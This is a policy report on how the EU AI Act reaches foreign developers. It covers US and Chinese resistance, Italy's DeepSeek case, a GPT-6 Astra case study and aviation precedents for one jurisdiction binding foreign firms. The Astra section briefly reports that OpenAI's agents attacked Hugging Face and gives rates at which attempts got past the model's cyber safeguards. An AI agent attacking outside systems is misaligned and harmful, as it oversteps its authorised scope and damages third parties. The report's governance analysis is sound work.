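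The protest over the Code of Practice directly targeted the AI Act, but the Commission published the Code less than three months later. No US tariff or visa ban is publicly known to have been a response to the Act. If the US imposed one, the EU could respond with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation that allows trade restrictions against countries that use economic pressure to change EU policy. Enough member states would first have to agree that the US pressure amounts to coercion.

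A threat can influence the Commission even if Washington never carries it out. The New Indian Express reported that an EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology. The Trade Representative's list of nine companies included Mistral, so retaliation could also hurt the EU's leading model developer. The Commission still sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in August and questioned them again in November. But a request puts little burden on a company, and a large fine would be a much better test of the Commission's resolve.

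On 29 September 2026, Trump and six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it cannot excuse a breach of the AI Act, although the auditors might produce documents the Commission could request. The Business Times reported that Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. The newspaper saw a softer American stance on international safety work, but Trump still opposed binding rules for the industry. The Commission also had a reason to avoid a quarrel, because it hoped for a global AI deal after the US elections in November, according to Uuk.

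### Whether the EU's rules discriminate

The US government complains that EU digital rules mainly burden American companies and take their money through fines. There is some evidence for this. By the end of 2024, the Commission had designated seven companies under the Digital Markets Act, and six were American. The limit on fines under the AI Act also depends on worldwide turnover, so a developer's US sales can raise the maximum fine it faces.

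The Commission replies that its rules apply to everyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based, and that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market. This is a good answer for the AI Act, because the compute threshold is the same for all companies and the August requests went to developers in Europe and Asia as well as the United States. The main formal difference is that only non-EU providers need an authorised representative, a small burden. American companies are affected most because they develop most of the leading models. The complaint would become much stronger if the Commission fined OpenAI for a failure that it tolerated from Mistral.

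After the June order, the Commission also warned that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report.

### China's limits on data for foreign authorities

Several Chinese companies received information requests in August 2026, and Chinese law may restrict how they answer. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without Chinese authorities' approval. The law does not define a law-enforcement body, but a regulator that can impose fines probably counts.

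A company that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to 5 million yuan, roughly €600,000, and may lose its business licence in serious cases. The people responsible can be fined too. These fines are far below the AI Act's €15 million, but China can enforce its penalties much more easily than the EU can against a laboratory whose staff and money are all in Hangzhou.

Article 36 leaves a company three ways to comply with an EU request. It can apply for approval, although the article sets no deadline for a decision. It can hand over data stored outside China. It can also rely on the technical documentation that its authorised representative already keeps in the EU, although the Chinese authorities might object if the company sent records there just so that the Commission could have them. For a model with public weights, Article 36 mainly protects test results, training records and incident logs.

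A Chinese developer would find it harder to plead force majeure than Anthropic would have in June. Article 36 had been in force for almost four years when the EU's rules on models began to apply, so a company that entered the EU market after that date knew about the conflict. The General Court's president was not persuaded when Nuctech, the Chinese scanner maker, argued that Chinese law stopped it from handing over emails. A company that had applied for approval and been refused would have a better case, at least for a lower fine.

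China also has rules from 2021, often called its blocking rules. They let the Ministry of Commerce forbid compliance with a foreign law that unjustifiably restricts Chinese companies' normal business with a *third* country. American sanctions on trade with Iran are the typical example. The AI Act concerns Chinese companies' business with the EU itself, so these rules are poorly suited to blocking it.

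### Beijing's position on the AI Act

China is not publicly known to have officially protested against the Act's rules on models or the August requests. Beijing would have some difficulty doing so, because its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls on AI suppliers to obey the laws of the foreign countries they supply. China's rules on generative AI, also from 2023, apply to foreign services offered to the public in China and let the authorities have services blocked if they break the rules.

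China has retaliated against EU enforcement before. A few months after the Commission searched Nuctech's offices in 2024, China's Ministry of Commerce opened an investigation into the EU's foreign-subsidies rules. In January 2025, the ministry concluded that the way the Commission applied them was a barrier to trade and investment. Beijing could respond similarly if the Commission fined Alibaba over one of its models.

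A fine would matter more to some Chinese companies than to others. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, earn money and have offices in Europe. As far as is known, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which both publish their models' weights, do little business there. They have less to lose by ignoring the EU, and Article 36 gives them a defensible reason to do so.

### Italy's action against DeepSeek

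Italy has already tried to regulate a Chinese AI laboratory. On 28 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released the model that made it famous, the Italian data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected, why, and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing Italians' data.

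DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores a day before the order, so the order did not cause its disappearance. People in Italy could still use the website for some time after the order, and anyone could download the weights. The authority acted within two days, far faster than the Commission could complete a case under the AI Act, but it stopped only part of the service.

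A second Italian authority, the competition and consumer regulator, had more success with a smaller demand. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case around the end of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. A Chinese laboratory with almost no presence in the EU may therefore cooperate if a demand is easy to meet and does not require it to disclose anything sensitive. It would have much less reason to give the AI Office its records on how it trained a model or tested it for dangerous capabilities.

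DeepSeek would find it harder to deny that the AI Act applies, because the Commission treats uploading weights that Europeans can download as placing a model on the EU market. But Article 93 lets the Commission address its requests only to the model's provider, not to an app store. In June 2025 the Berlin data protection commissioner got around a similar problem by reporting DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which obliged both companies to consider the report. European authorities could use such reports to make a Chinese chatbot harder to find, but they would not learn from them how dangerous the model is.

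## Whether an EU finding could stand in for an international determination

Suppose several governments agreed to stop their companies from training more powerful AI models once any model could break into well-protected computer systems without human help. That skill would be a capability trigger, a level of AI capability that the parties agree in advance will set off some action. Someone would then have to decide whether a model had reached that level. An international determination is a finding on that question by a body or procedure that several states have accepted as binding.

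No such body exists for AI, and negotiating one could take years. The EU already has a law that covers many foreign developers and an office that can test their models. It might therefore be quicker to use an EU finding, meaning any conclusion under the AI Act that a model poses systemic risk.

An EU finding would stand in for an international determination if developers and other states treated it as settling whether a model had reached the trigger. They wouldn't have to accept EU law in general. The Canadian government, for example, would only have to act on an EU finding as it would on one from a body it had helped to set up.

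### The argument in five premises

The case for using an EU finding in this way rests on five claims:

1. Every developer able to reach the trigger is subject to EU law.
2. The EU finding concerns the capability in question.
3. The Commission can make the finding in time.
4. The finding changes what developers do outside the EU.
5. Other governments accept it.

The argument holds only if all five are true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8^5, or about 33%.

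### Developers outside the Act

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models in the EU, and the Commission's guidelines also cover Chinese laboratories whose model weights Europeans can download. Most companies that can build a leading model are therefore subject to the Act for at least some of their models. But a company can exclude the EU from its licences, and a model may acquire a dangerous skill during training, before the Act clearly applies to it.

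Military projects are a more lasting gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the AI Act excludes systems intended exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and that other countries' rules have similar exclusions. Governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents. A military hacking tool could well reach a cyber trigger without the AI Office knowing about it.

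If everyone must stop training once any model reaches the trigger, the Commission only has to catch the first such model for the halt to begin. That model is quite likely to come from a large American company that sells in the EU. This narrows the gap, but the company might be using the model only internally. Governments would also have to check every developer, including military ones, to know whether everyone was respecting the halt.

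### Compute and measured capability

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 40 models are above the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that they pose systemic risk. Suppose also that only four models in the world can break into well-protected systems, three of them above the threshold and one below. A government that treated the presumption as proof that a model can do this would be wrong about 37 of the 40 models and would miss one of the four dangerous ones. A count of operations also can't show whether a model is good at hacking, biology or neither.

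The Act's underlying standard is closer to a capability test, but it compares a model with the most advanced models, whereas a capability trigger would normally be fixed. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in 2023 but could not have attacked a hardened system on its own. A model that can do so in 2026 will still be able to in 2030, even if newer models are far more capable.

The Commission can narrow this gap by designating a model under Annex XIII, whose criteria include performance in evaluations, autonomy and access to tools. It can also order an evaluation that tests for the exact skill named in the trigger. EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions, so a designation could record, for example, that the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and exploited them. Other states could rely on those reasons even if the legal conclusion is only that the model poses systemic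 risk.

Governments relying on an EU finding would have to read the Commission's reasons closely, because Annex XIII also lets it consider a model's size and number of users. The Commission could designate a popular model without testing it for dangerous skills. It also has no duty to test whether a model meets a trigger that other governments have chosen.

A further objection is that developers influence what a test result means. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces the Act using definitions that providers partly set. Providers decide what counts as "safe", what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing.

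The decision to stop testing can change the answer. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and each attempt is independent:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.999^n, where n is the number of attempts

The chance of seeing at least one success is about 10% with 100 attempts and over 99.9% with 10,000. One developer could therefore honestly report that its model had failed, while another reported that the same model had succeeded.

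Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling providers how to make them. That would help other governments interpret a result, but a trigger also needs a fixed test. The AI Office could provide one by running its own evaluation with a published number of attempts. The second premise is therefore plausible for a finding based on a Commission evaluation, but false for one based on compute alone.

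### Whether the Commission would be quick enough

The EU's fastest finding is the compute presumption, which needs no decision by the Commission, but other governments learn the least about the model from it. To measure a capability, the Commission has to request information, consult the member states' AI Board, order access and run tests, and the provider may object during this process.

The EU had a poor record of getting access to AI models before August 2026, when it depended on companies to offer it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited more than three months for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and an EU official admitted to AFP that such a delay could happen again, according to The New Indian Express. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, the Commission had not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or another department would receive it, according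 to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

The scientific panel, the 60 experts who can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, was also late. The Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before it gained its full powers, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That year began in August 2025, but the Commission announced the panel's appointment only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for the first ten months there was no panel to send alerts.

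The Commission can now order access, and the AI Office must deal with a complete alert from the panel within two weeks. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories so that officials could see results while a model was still in training. But the laboratories would probably have to agree, and the US government could stop American laboratories from admitting foreign officials. Without such teams, the Commission could make a capability finding before a model's release only if the developer cooperated early or the new model was a version of one already on sale in the EU.

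### Duties to mitigate and orders to halt

An EU finding requires the provider to assess and mitigate risk but lets it keep training. A capability trigger may require the provider to stop training, and the Commission cannot order a company abroad to do that.

For most leading models, a new EU finding would change little. Suppose a model passes the compute threshold in January and gains the ability to attack hardened systems in June, after further training. The model is already classified as posing systemic risk in January, so its legal status doesn't change in June. The provider has to reassess the risks and the Commission can ask for stronger safeguards, but the provider doesn't take on a new set of duties. The finding would also concern only one company's model, whereas a halt might have to cover all its competitors.

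Market pressure seems too weak to fill this gap. The Brussels effect works best for duties that a company can perform once for all its markets, such as a safety test. A company that stopped training would risk losing its place in the world market to a competitor that continued. Few companies would take that risk to keep their European sales.

The argument can be repaired if national law, instead of the AI Act, imposes the halt. Governments could legislate that training must stop when the Commission publishes a specified finding. The Commission would then only make the finding, and each government would enforce the halt at home, where it can send inspectors and close a data centre. This version requires much more than the original from the governments that would have to accept the finding.

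### The scientific panel and the absent governments

The scientific panel is the part of the EU's system that most resembles an international expert body. According to the European Commission, 11 of its 60 members are nationals of countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). They include two Americans, one Chinese national and two Canadians, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. A capability trigger might well concern the same subjects.

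The panel's rules nevertheless make it a European body. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), at least four-fifths of the members must be EU or EEA nationals. Issuing an alert takes a simple majority, 31 of the 60 members. The 49 European members could issue one alone, while the other 11 are too few even to ask the AI Office for information from a provider, which takes 20. All members serve in a personal capacity, so the Chinese and American members do not represent their governments.

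The rules protect panel members' independence from companies fairly well. During their two-year term, members may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement. They must also declare their interests publicly. They are less independent of the Commission, which selects them, appoints a chair whom the panel recommends, and chooses who works on each task. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly run the panel's secretariat.

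The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can prepare an alert on its own initiative, and that the alert can lead the Commission to designate a model. But the AI Office may close the alert without acting on it. The panel therefore only advises the Commission, which makes the decision without a vote from any government outside the EU.

Foreign governments may not be able to read the advice. The Commission publishes the panel's opinions unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The EU would find the last exception hard to explain to a government it had asked to halt its own companies' work.

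In other fields, governments rely on foreign regulators. Many smaller countries approve medicines based largely on assessments by the American or European medicines agency, although they have no vote in either. They trust the evidence and avoid repeating the work. If the AI Office published convincing tests, governments could accept its conclusions about AI models for the same reasons.

The comparison works best for countries with no leading AI developer. Chile, for example, loses little if it relies on a European assessment of an American model. But the US and Chinese governments would be letting European officials make a decision that could stop their most valuable companies, which compete with Mistral in the European market. In November 2026, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military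 SI*. His administration seems unlikely to agree to be bound by a finding from Brussels. The fifth premise is therefore false for the US and China, the countries that matter most to a halt.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows what an EU finding could have added in practice. On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI model had done so. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

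- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested whether Astra could turn known flaws into working attacks, and it got a perfect score. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

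The events around the finding took less than six weeks. OpenAI's August dates and the date of its finding come from the same announcement and from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The release date and ENISA's date come from Benin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
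|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission gains the power to order access to models |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra has reached the Critical level |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | OpenAI says Astra has reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Astra |

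OpenAI sells its models in the EU, so the Act would cover Astra once European customers could use it. Before the release, the Commission would have needed another argument to apply the Act, such as a close relationship between Astra and a model already on sale.

OpenAI does not publish its training compute, but training Astra very probably took more than 10^25 operations. If so, the Act presumed that the model posed systemic risk before OpenAI had tested its hacking ability. That finding would have come in time, but it would have given other governments no information about cyberattacks.

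OpenAI's first condition concerns many critical systems, but its published evidence describes attacks on one browser and one operating system. A Commission evaluation could have helped address this gap by testing Astra on the software of a bank or a power company. The evaluators would have needed a version with fewer safeguards, since the one on general sale refuses much of this work. OpenAI's own V8 results came from a version it reserves for selected cybersecurity users.

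The evaluation would almost certainly have come too late to influence the release. If the panel had sent a complete alert on 10 August, three days after OpenAI's warning, the AI Office could have taken until 24 August to decide what to do. It would then have had ten days before the release to obtain information, consult the Board, order access and test the model. In fact, ENISA received access about a week after the launch, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Astra before the release.

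Article 55 of the AI Act puts duties on providers, and Article 92 gives the Commission its power to test models. Punto Informatico nonetheless says Article 55 lets regulators examine models directly, and describes ENISA's tests of Astra and Mythos 5 as one of the article's first practical uses. ENISA's testing of Astra was not a ruling under the Act, though the AI Office could use the results as evidence.

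An EU check would have been more useful for Astra's safeguards than for its capabilities. A developer that calls its own model dangerous takes on extra work and delays its release, so that claim is fairly credible. A claim that the safeguards are good enough is less credible, because it allows the developer to start selling. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI's other safeguards might stop some of these. Evaluators could have tried new ways to get round the safeguards and told the Commission whether they agreed with OpenAI's conclusion.

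If they had disagreed, the Commission could have asked OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards, made its promises binding, or restricted Astra in the EU. OpenAI had already taken some similar steps voluntarily. It paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, delayed parts of Astra's development, and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking skills. The EU would have added an outside check and a penalty for breaking the promises.

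None of this would have produced a halt. OpenAI restarted its large training run under stricter security four days before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. Restarting the run was consistent with a duty to mitigate risk. A trigger that required a halt would have obliged OpenAI to keep the run paused, but the EU could not have enforced that in the United States. A finding about Astra would also have left Anthropic, Google and the Chinese laboratories free to continue. No government had promised to treat either OpenAI's announcement or an EU finding as settling the matter.

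### EU test results as evidence

An EU finding could still play a smaller role in an international system, the least demanding being to serve as evidence. An international body would make the determination, using test results from the AI Office and possibly from national institutes elsewhere. It could compare the results and ask for further tests if they conflicted. The EU would not have to cover every developer, and other governments would not have to accept its conclusion in advance.

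Confidentiality would be the main difficulty. Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreed to protect it adequately, but it does not clearly cover exchanges with an international body. The developer's home government might also object to sharing the information, since a detailed description of a working cyberattack could help attackers. The Commission could share success rates and test methods more easily than the attacks themselves.

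### Findings that other countries adopt

Other states could also adopt EU findings by reference, so that a decision made in Brussels would have consequences under their own laws. Great Britain does something similar with products by letting manufacturers sell many goods there with the EU's CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are the most likely to accept EU findings on AI models, because they already take over most EU single-market laws through the EEA Agreement.

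A government could decide whether to adopt each EU finding as it came, or agree in advance to adopt them all. If a minister in Ottawa had to approve each one, Canada would keep control but might act months later. Automatic adoption would be faster, but Canadian companies would be subject to decisions that no Canadian official had made. Benifei, the European Parliament's negotiator on the Act, wants the EU to work more closely with middle powers such as Canada, and says that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has promised to do so.

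Developers would have more reason to respect an EU finding if several other countries adopted it. A company that earns 2% of its revenue in the EU may prefer to leave the EU market. If countries that supply another 8% adopted the same finding, the company would have 10% of its revenue at stake. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of an official EU list of models with systemic risk, so other countries would have little to adopt.

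### The EU as enforcer of an agreed standard

In a third role, the EU would use its market to enforce a standard that states had agreed on. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or AI projects, by checking whether each country met international standards for overseeing AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU's scientific panel, was one of the paper's twelve authors.

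Participating states would enforce the standards through trade. They could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop exporting specialised hardware and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. Certification could require a country to adopt both measures. A country that wanted to keep trading with the others would then have to supervise its own developers and restrict trade with countries that did not supervise theirs.

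The proposal borrows from the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, argues that purely national and regional approaches will not be enough, because AI's harms and supply chains cross borders. That reasoning also counts against leaving the whole decision to the EU.

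Under this plan, the EU and the other members would agree on a standard and the new organisation would decide which countries met it, so the EU would not need to persuade the US government that its own finding was right. The EU would then enforce the organisation's decisions at its border, where its legal power is strongest.

As it stands, the AI Act could not block ordinary goods that a company abroad designed or made with AI, because it regulates only models and AI systems. If a factory in an uncertified country used a banned model to design a car, the Act would not keep the car out of the EU. To block such goods, the EU would have to pass a new law, find a way to trace which AI a supplier had used, and defend the ban under world trade rules.

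Export restrictions may suit the EU better. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips in quantity. By restricting the sale and maintenance of those machines, the Netherlands could put pressure on a country that earns nothing from selling AI to Europeans. The effect would be slow, because the country could keep using the chips it already had.

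A more serious problem is that the organisation would judge whole countries. If one American laboratory broke the standard and the US government did nothing, the organisation would have to withdraw certification from the United States, and other members would have to restrict trade with the world's largest economy. The Financial Action Task Force has never put the United States on its list of countries under increased monitoring, although its 2016 review found serious gaps in American rules on identifying who owns companies. An AI organisation would probably be just as cautious. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not close the military gap.

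### Von der Leyen's claim and the US-China dialogue

In September 2026, von der Leyen argued that the AI Act puts Europe "in the position to shape global efforts" at regulation, The New Indian Express reported. She also proposed talks with the leading laboratories about how to "pace" the technology. Soares reports that she made the proposal in her State of the Union speech on 16 September.

The claim has some merit, since the EU has legal duties, testing powers and staff that a future international system would need. But its influence so far depends on companies and governments that have other choices. Nine days after the speech, the United States and China agreed on a bilateral arrangement.

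The White House called its AI talks with China the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are otherwise much the same. The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next exchange is due in November.

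US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November.

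This arrangement does not provide an international determination either, because an incident channel deals with events after they happen and a capability trigger is meant to prevent them. The threshold for reporting an incident is also unsettled. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. By 17 November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

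The EU is ahead on the domestic part, because the Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The EU also has a legal definition of the models it wants to supervise. Before the September summit, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that Triolo expected the Americans and Chinese to start with basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model". The two countries could borrow from the EU's definitions and test methods without accepting its authority.

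Unlike the EU, the United States and China could order most leading developers to stop training and send officials to check, because those developers have their staff and data centres in one of the two countries. If the two governments agreed on what would trigger a halt, they could enforce it without the EU. But VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that their relationship allows.

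## Aviation cases in which one jurisdiction bound foreign companies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for airlines and audits how well governments supervise them. It can't force a government to correct the failings its auditors find. The EU and the United States therefore assess foreign airlines and aviation authorities themselves, and the countries concerned have often responded by improving their supervision. But when the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions, larger countries resisted and the EU exempted intercontinental flights.

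### The EU Air Safety List

European countries used to ban unsafe foreign airlines separately, so airlines could easily get around the bans. In 2005, an airline banned by some countries moved its flights to the nearest airports in countries that still admitted it, and its passengers travelled there by bus. Airlines from the countries that had banned it also faced retaliation, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019). After several fatal crashes that summer, the EU adopted a regulation that allows a single ban for all its airspace.

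The Commission decides which airlines to ban, on its own initiative or at a member state's request. It submits each proposal to the Air Safety Committee, a group of aviation experts from the member states that votes by qualified majority. By 2019 the committee had approved every proposal unanimously. The airline has at least ten working days to comment and can ask for a hearing. The ordinary procedure takes at least six weeks, but in an emergency the Commission can impose a temporary ban immediately and consult the committee within ten working days.

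The Commission judges foreign airlines against ICAO's standards and not the EU's own, which are sometimes stricter, as the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2023) explain. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005), its evidence can include:

- inspections of the airline's aircraft at airports;
- ICAO's audits of the authority that supervises the airline;
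- information about accidents and serious incidents;
- bans by other countries;
- assessments by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, which must authorise foreign airlines before they can fly to the EU.

The Commission can treat an airline's failure to answer safety questions properly as a further reason to ban it. EASA also inspects airlines abroad. In April 2025 it spent two days inspecting TAAG Angola Airlines at the airline's premises and found serious failings, according to an EU legal text on Europalov. Later that month, EASA told the airline that it intended to suspend its authorisation.

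A fully banned airline may not fly to, from or over the EU, but it can still sell tickets for flights that a permitted airline operates for it. If a country's authority supervises its airlines badly, the Commission can ban every airline it oversees. After the June 2026 update, the list had 154 banned airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate supervision, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Another 22 were Russian. The Commission had listed Russian airlines for flying leased Western aircraft that Russia had unlawfully re-registered after invading Ukraine and that no longer had valid airworthiness certificates.

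A ban also has effects outside the EU. The European Commission's evaluation found that listed airlines pay more for insurance and that some other countries unofficially copy the bans. In a 2026 survey, only 8% of Europeans said they would book a flight on a listed airline.

To get off the list, an airline must show that it has fixed the problems and that its national authority can keep it safe. The Commission may visit the country to check. If the authority was the problem, the government has to reform it first. Kyrgyzstan's airlines left the list in June 2026 after 20 years. The Kyrgyz authority's efforts included suspending the operating certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026) reported that each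 airline still needed approval before it could start flights to the EU.

### Whether the list improved safety oversight

The best evidence comes from individual countries such as Kazakhstan, where officials and airlines told the Commission's evaluators that the ban had led to an ambitious reform of the aviation sector. By June 2018, the airlines of seven countries had come off the list. But some countries that the Commission listed in 2006 were still on it in 2019, because the ban had not led to similar reforms.

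The evaluation also cites airport inspections of foreign aircraft, in which the average score for problems found (lower is better) fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.65 in February 2018. This doesn't prove that the list made airlines safer. The worst airlines could no longer land in the EU, so their aircraft were no longer inspected there, and the average could have fallen even if no airline had improved. Safety may also have improved for other reasons.

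The evaluators report a consensus among the people they consulted that the list had raised standards abroad. However, 71 of the 103 valid responses to their survey came from EU bodies or member states' authorities, and the Commission was evaluating its own work. A more independent source, William Voss of the Flight Safety Foundation, said the EU's list had had a "pretty strong effect" (Werfelman, 2009). The foundation had initially opposed blacklists.

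The EU's findings also tend to agree with ICAO's. According to the Commission's first report on the list, summarised by AeroSafety World (2010), the EU had typically banned airlines from countries that did very badly in ICAO audits. So the EU was mostly adding a penalty to a conclusion an international body had already reached.

### American ratings of foreign aviation authorities

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates countries, not individual airlines. A small team typically spends a week with the country's aviation authority and checks eight areas against International Civil Aviation Organization standards, including the authority's laws, staff training and surveillance of airlines. The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if it meets the standards in all eight areas and in Category 2 if it fails in any, according to the agency's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)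 Program*.

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled flights there. The United States makes that permission depend on the rating, but does not claim authority over foreign regulators. The penalty is milder than an EU ban. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. According to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), the rating does not apply to an airline's domestic flights or its flights to third countries.

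The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021 after an assessment that had begun the previous October. Delta had to stop selling seats on Aeromexico flights under its own name, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021). Aeromexico could not fly its newly delivered planes to the US, while foreign competitors could add flights. The head of Mexico's airline association estimated the cost to Mexican airlines at more than $1 billion, Skift (2023) reported. Mexican airlines also lost about five percentage points of the US-Mexico market, though sources differ on the level. Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) reports a fall from 32% to about 27%, and Mexico Now's *Mexican airlines recover market share against U.S. airlines* reports a fall from 26.5% to 21%.

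The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times to help its aviation authority fix the problems, and restored Category 1 in September 2023, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). The rating is not permanent, and in an August 2026 audit the FAA made 21 observations on 339 items. It will give Mexico the final result in February 2027, according to Cuarto Poder's *Mantiene México categoría 1 en seguridad aérea*.

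A national regulator applying international standards can reach a different conclusion from the international body. ICAO found two significant safety concerns in its December 2012 audit of India and confirmed in August 2013 that India had resolved them. The FAA then did its own audit and downgraded India from Category 1 in January 2014, according to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026). Indian government records quoted in Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight* give a shortage of flight operations inspectors as the main reason. India accepted the American finding in practice and regained Category 1 in April 2015.

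### Emissions trading for foreign airlines

In the EU's emissions trading system, companies must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the total number of allowances. Directive 2008/101 extended the system to aviation from 2012. With some exceptions, it covered every airline's flights to and from EU airports, and it counted emissions from the whole journey. Airlines received most of their allowances free at first. An airline that surrendered too few faced a penalty of €100 for each tonne not covered and, as a last resort, a ban on operating in the EU.

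The EU acted because international talks had produced little. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to work through ICAO to limit aviation emissions, but ICAO still had no binding scheme in 2008. The directive allowed the EU to exempt incoming flights from countries that took equivalent measures.

American airlines and their trade association challenged the directive in London, and the High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice. They argued that the EU was regulating flights over other countries and the high seas. They calculated that only about 9% of the emissions from a flight from San Francisco to London occurred in EU airspace.

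The Court upheld the directive in December 2011, in case C-366/10. It held that the Chicago Convention did not bind the EU because the EU is not a party to it. It accepted that customary international law did bind the EU, but said it would review the directive only for manifest errors. The Court reasoned that the directive applied only when an airline chose to use an EU airport, not when its aircraft merely flew over the United States or the Atlantic. An aircraft at an EU airport was under the EU's full jurisdiction, so the EU could require allowances for the entire flight, even though most of the emissions occurred outside the EU.

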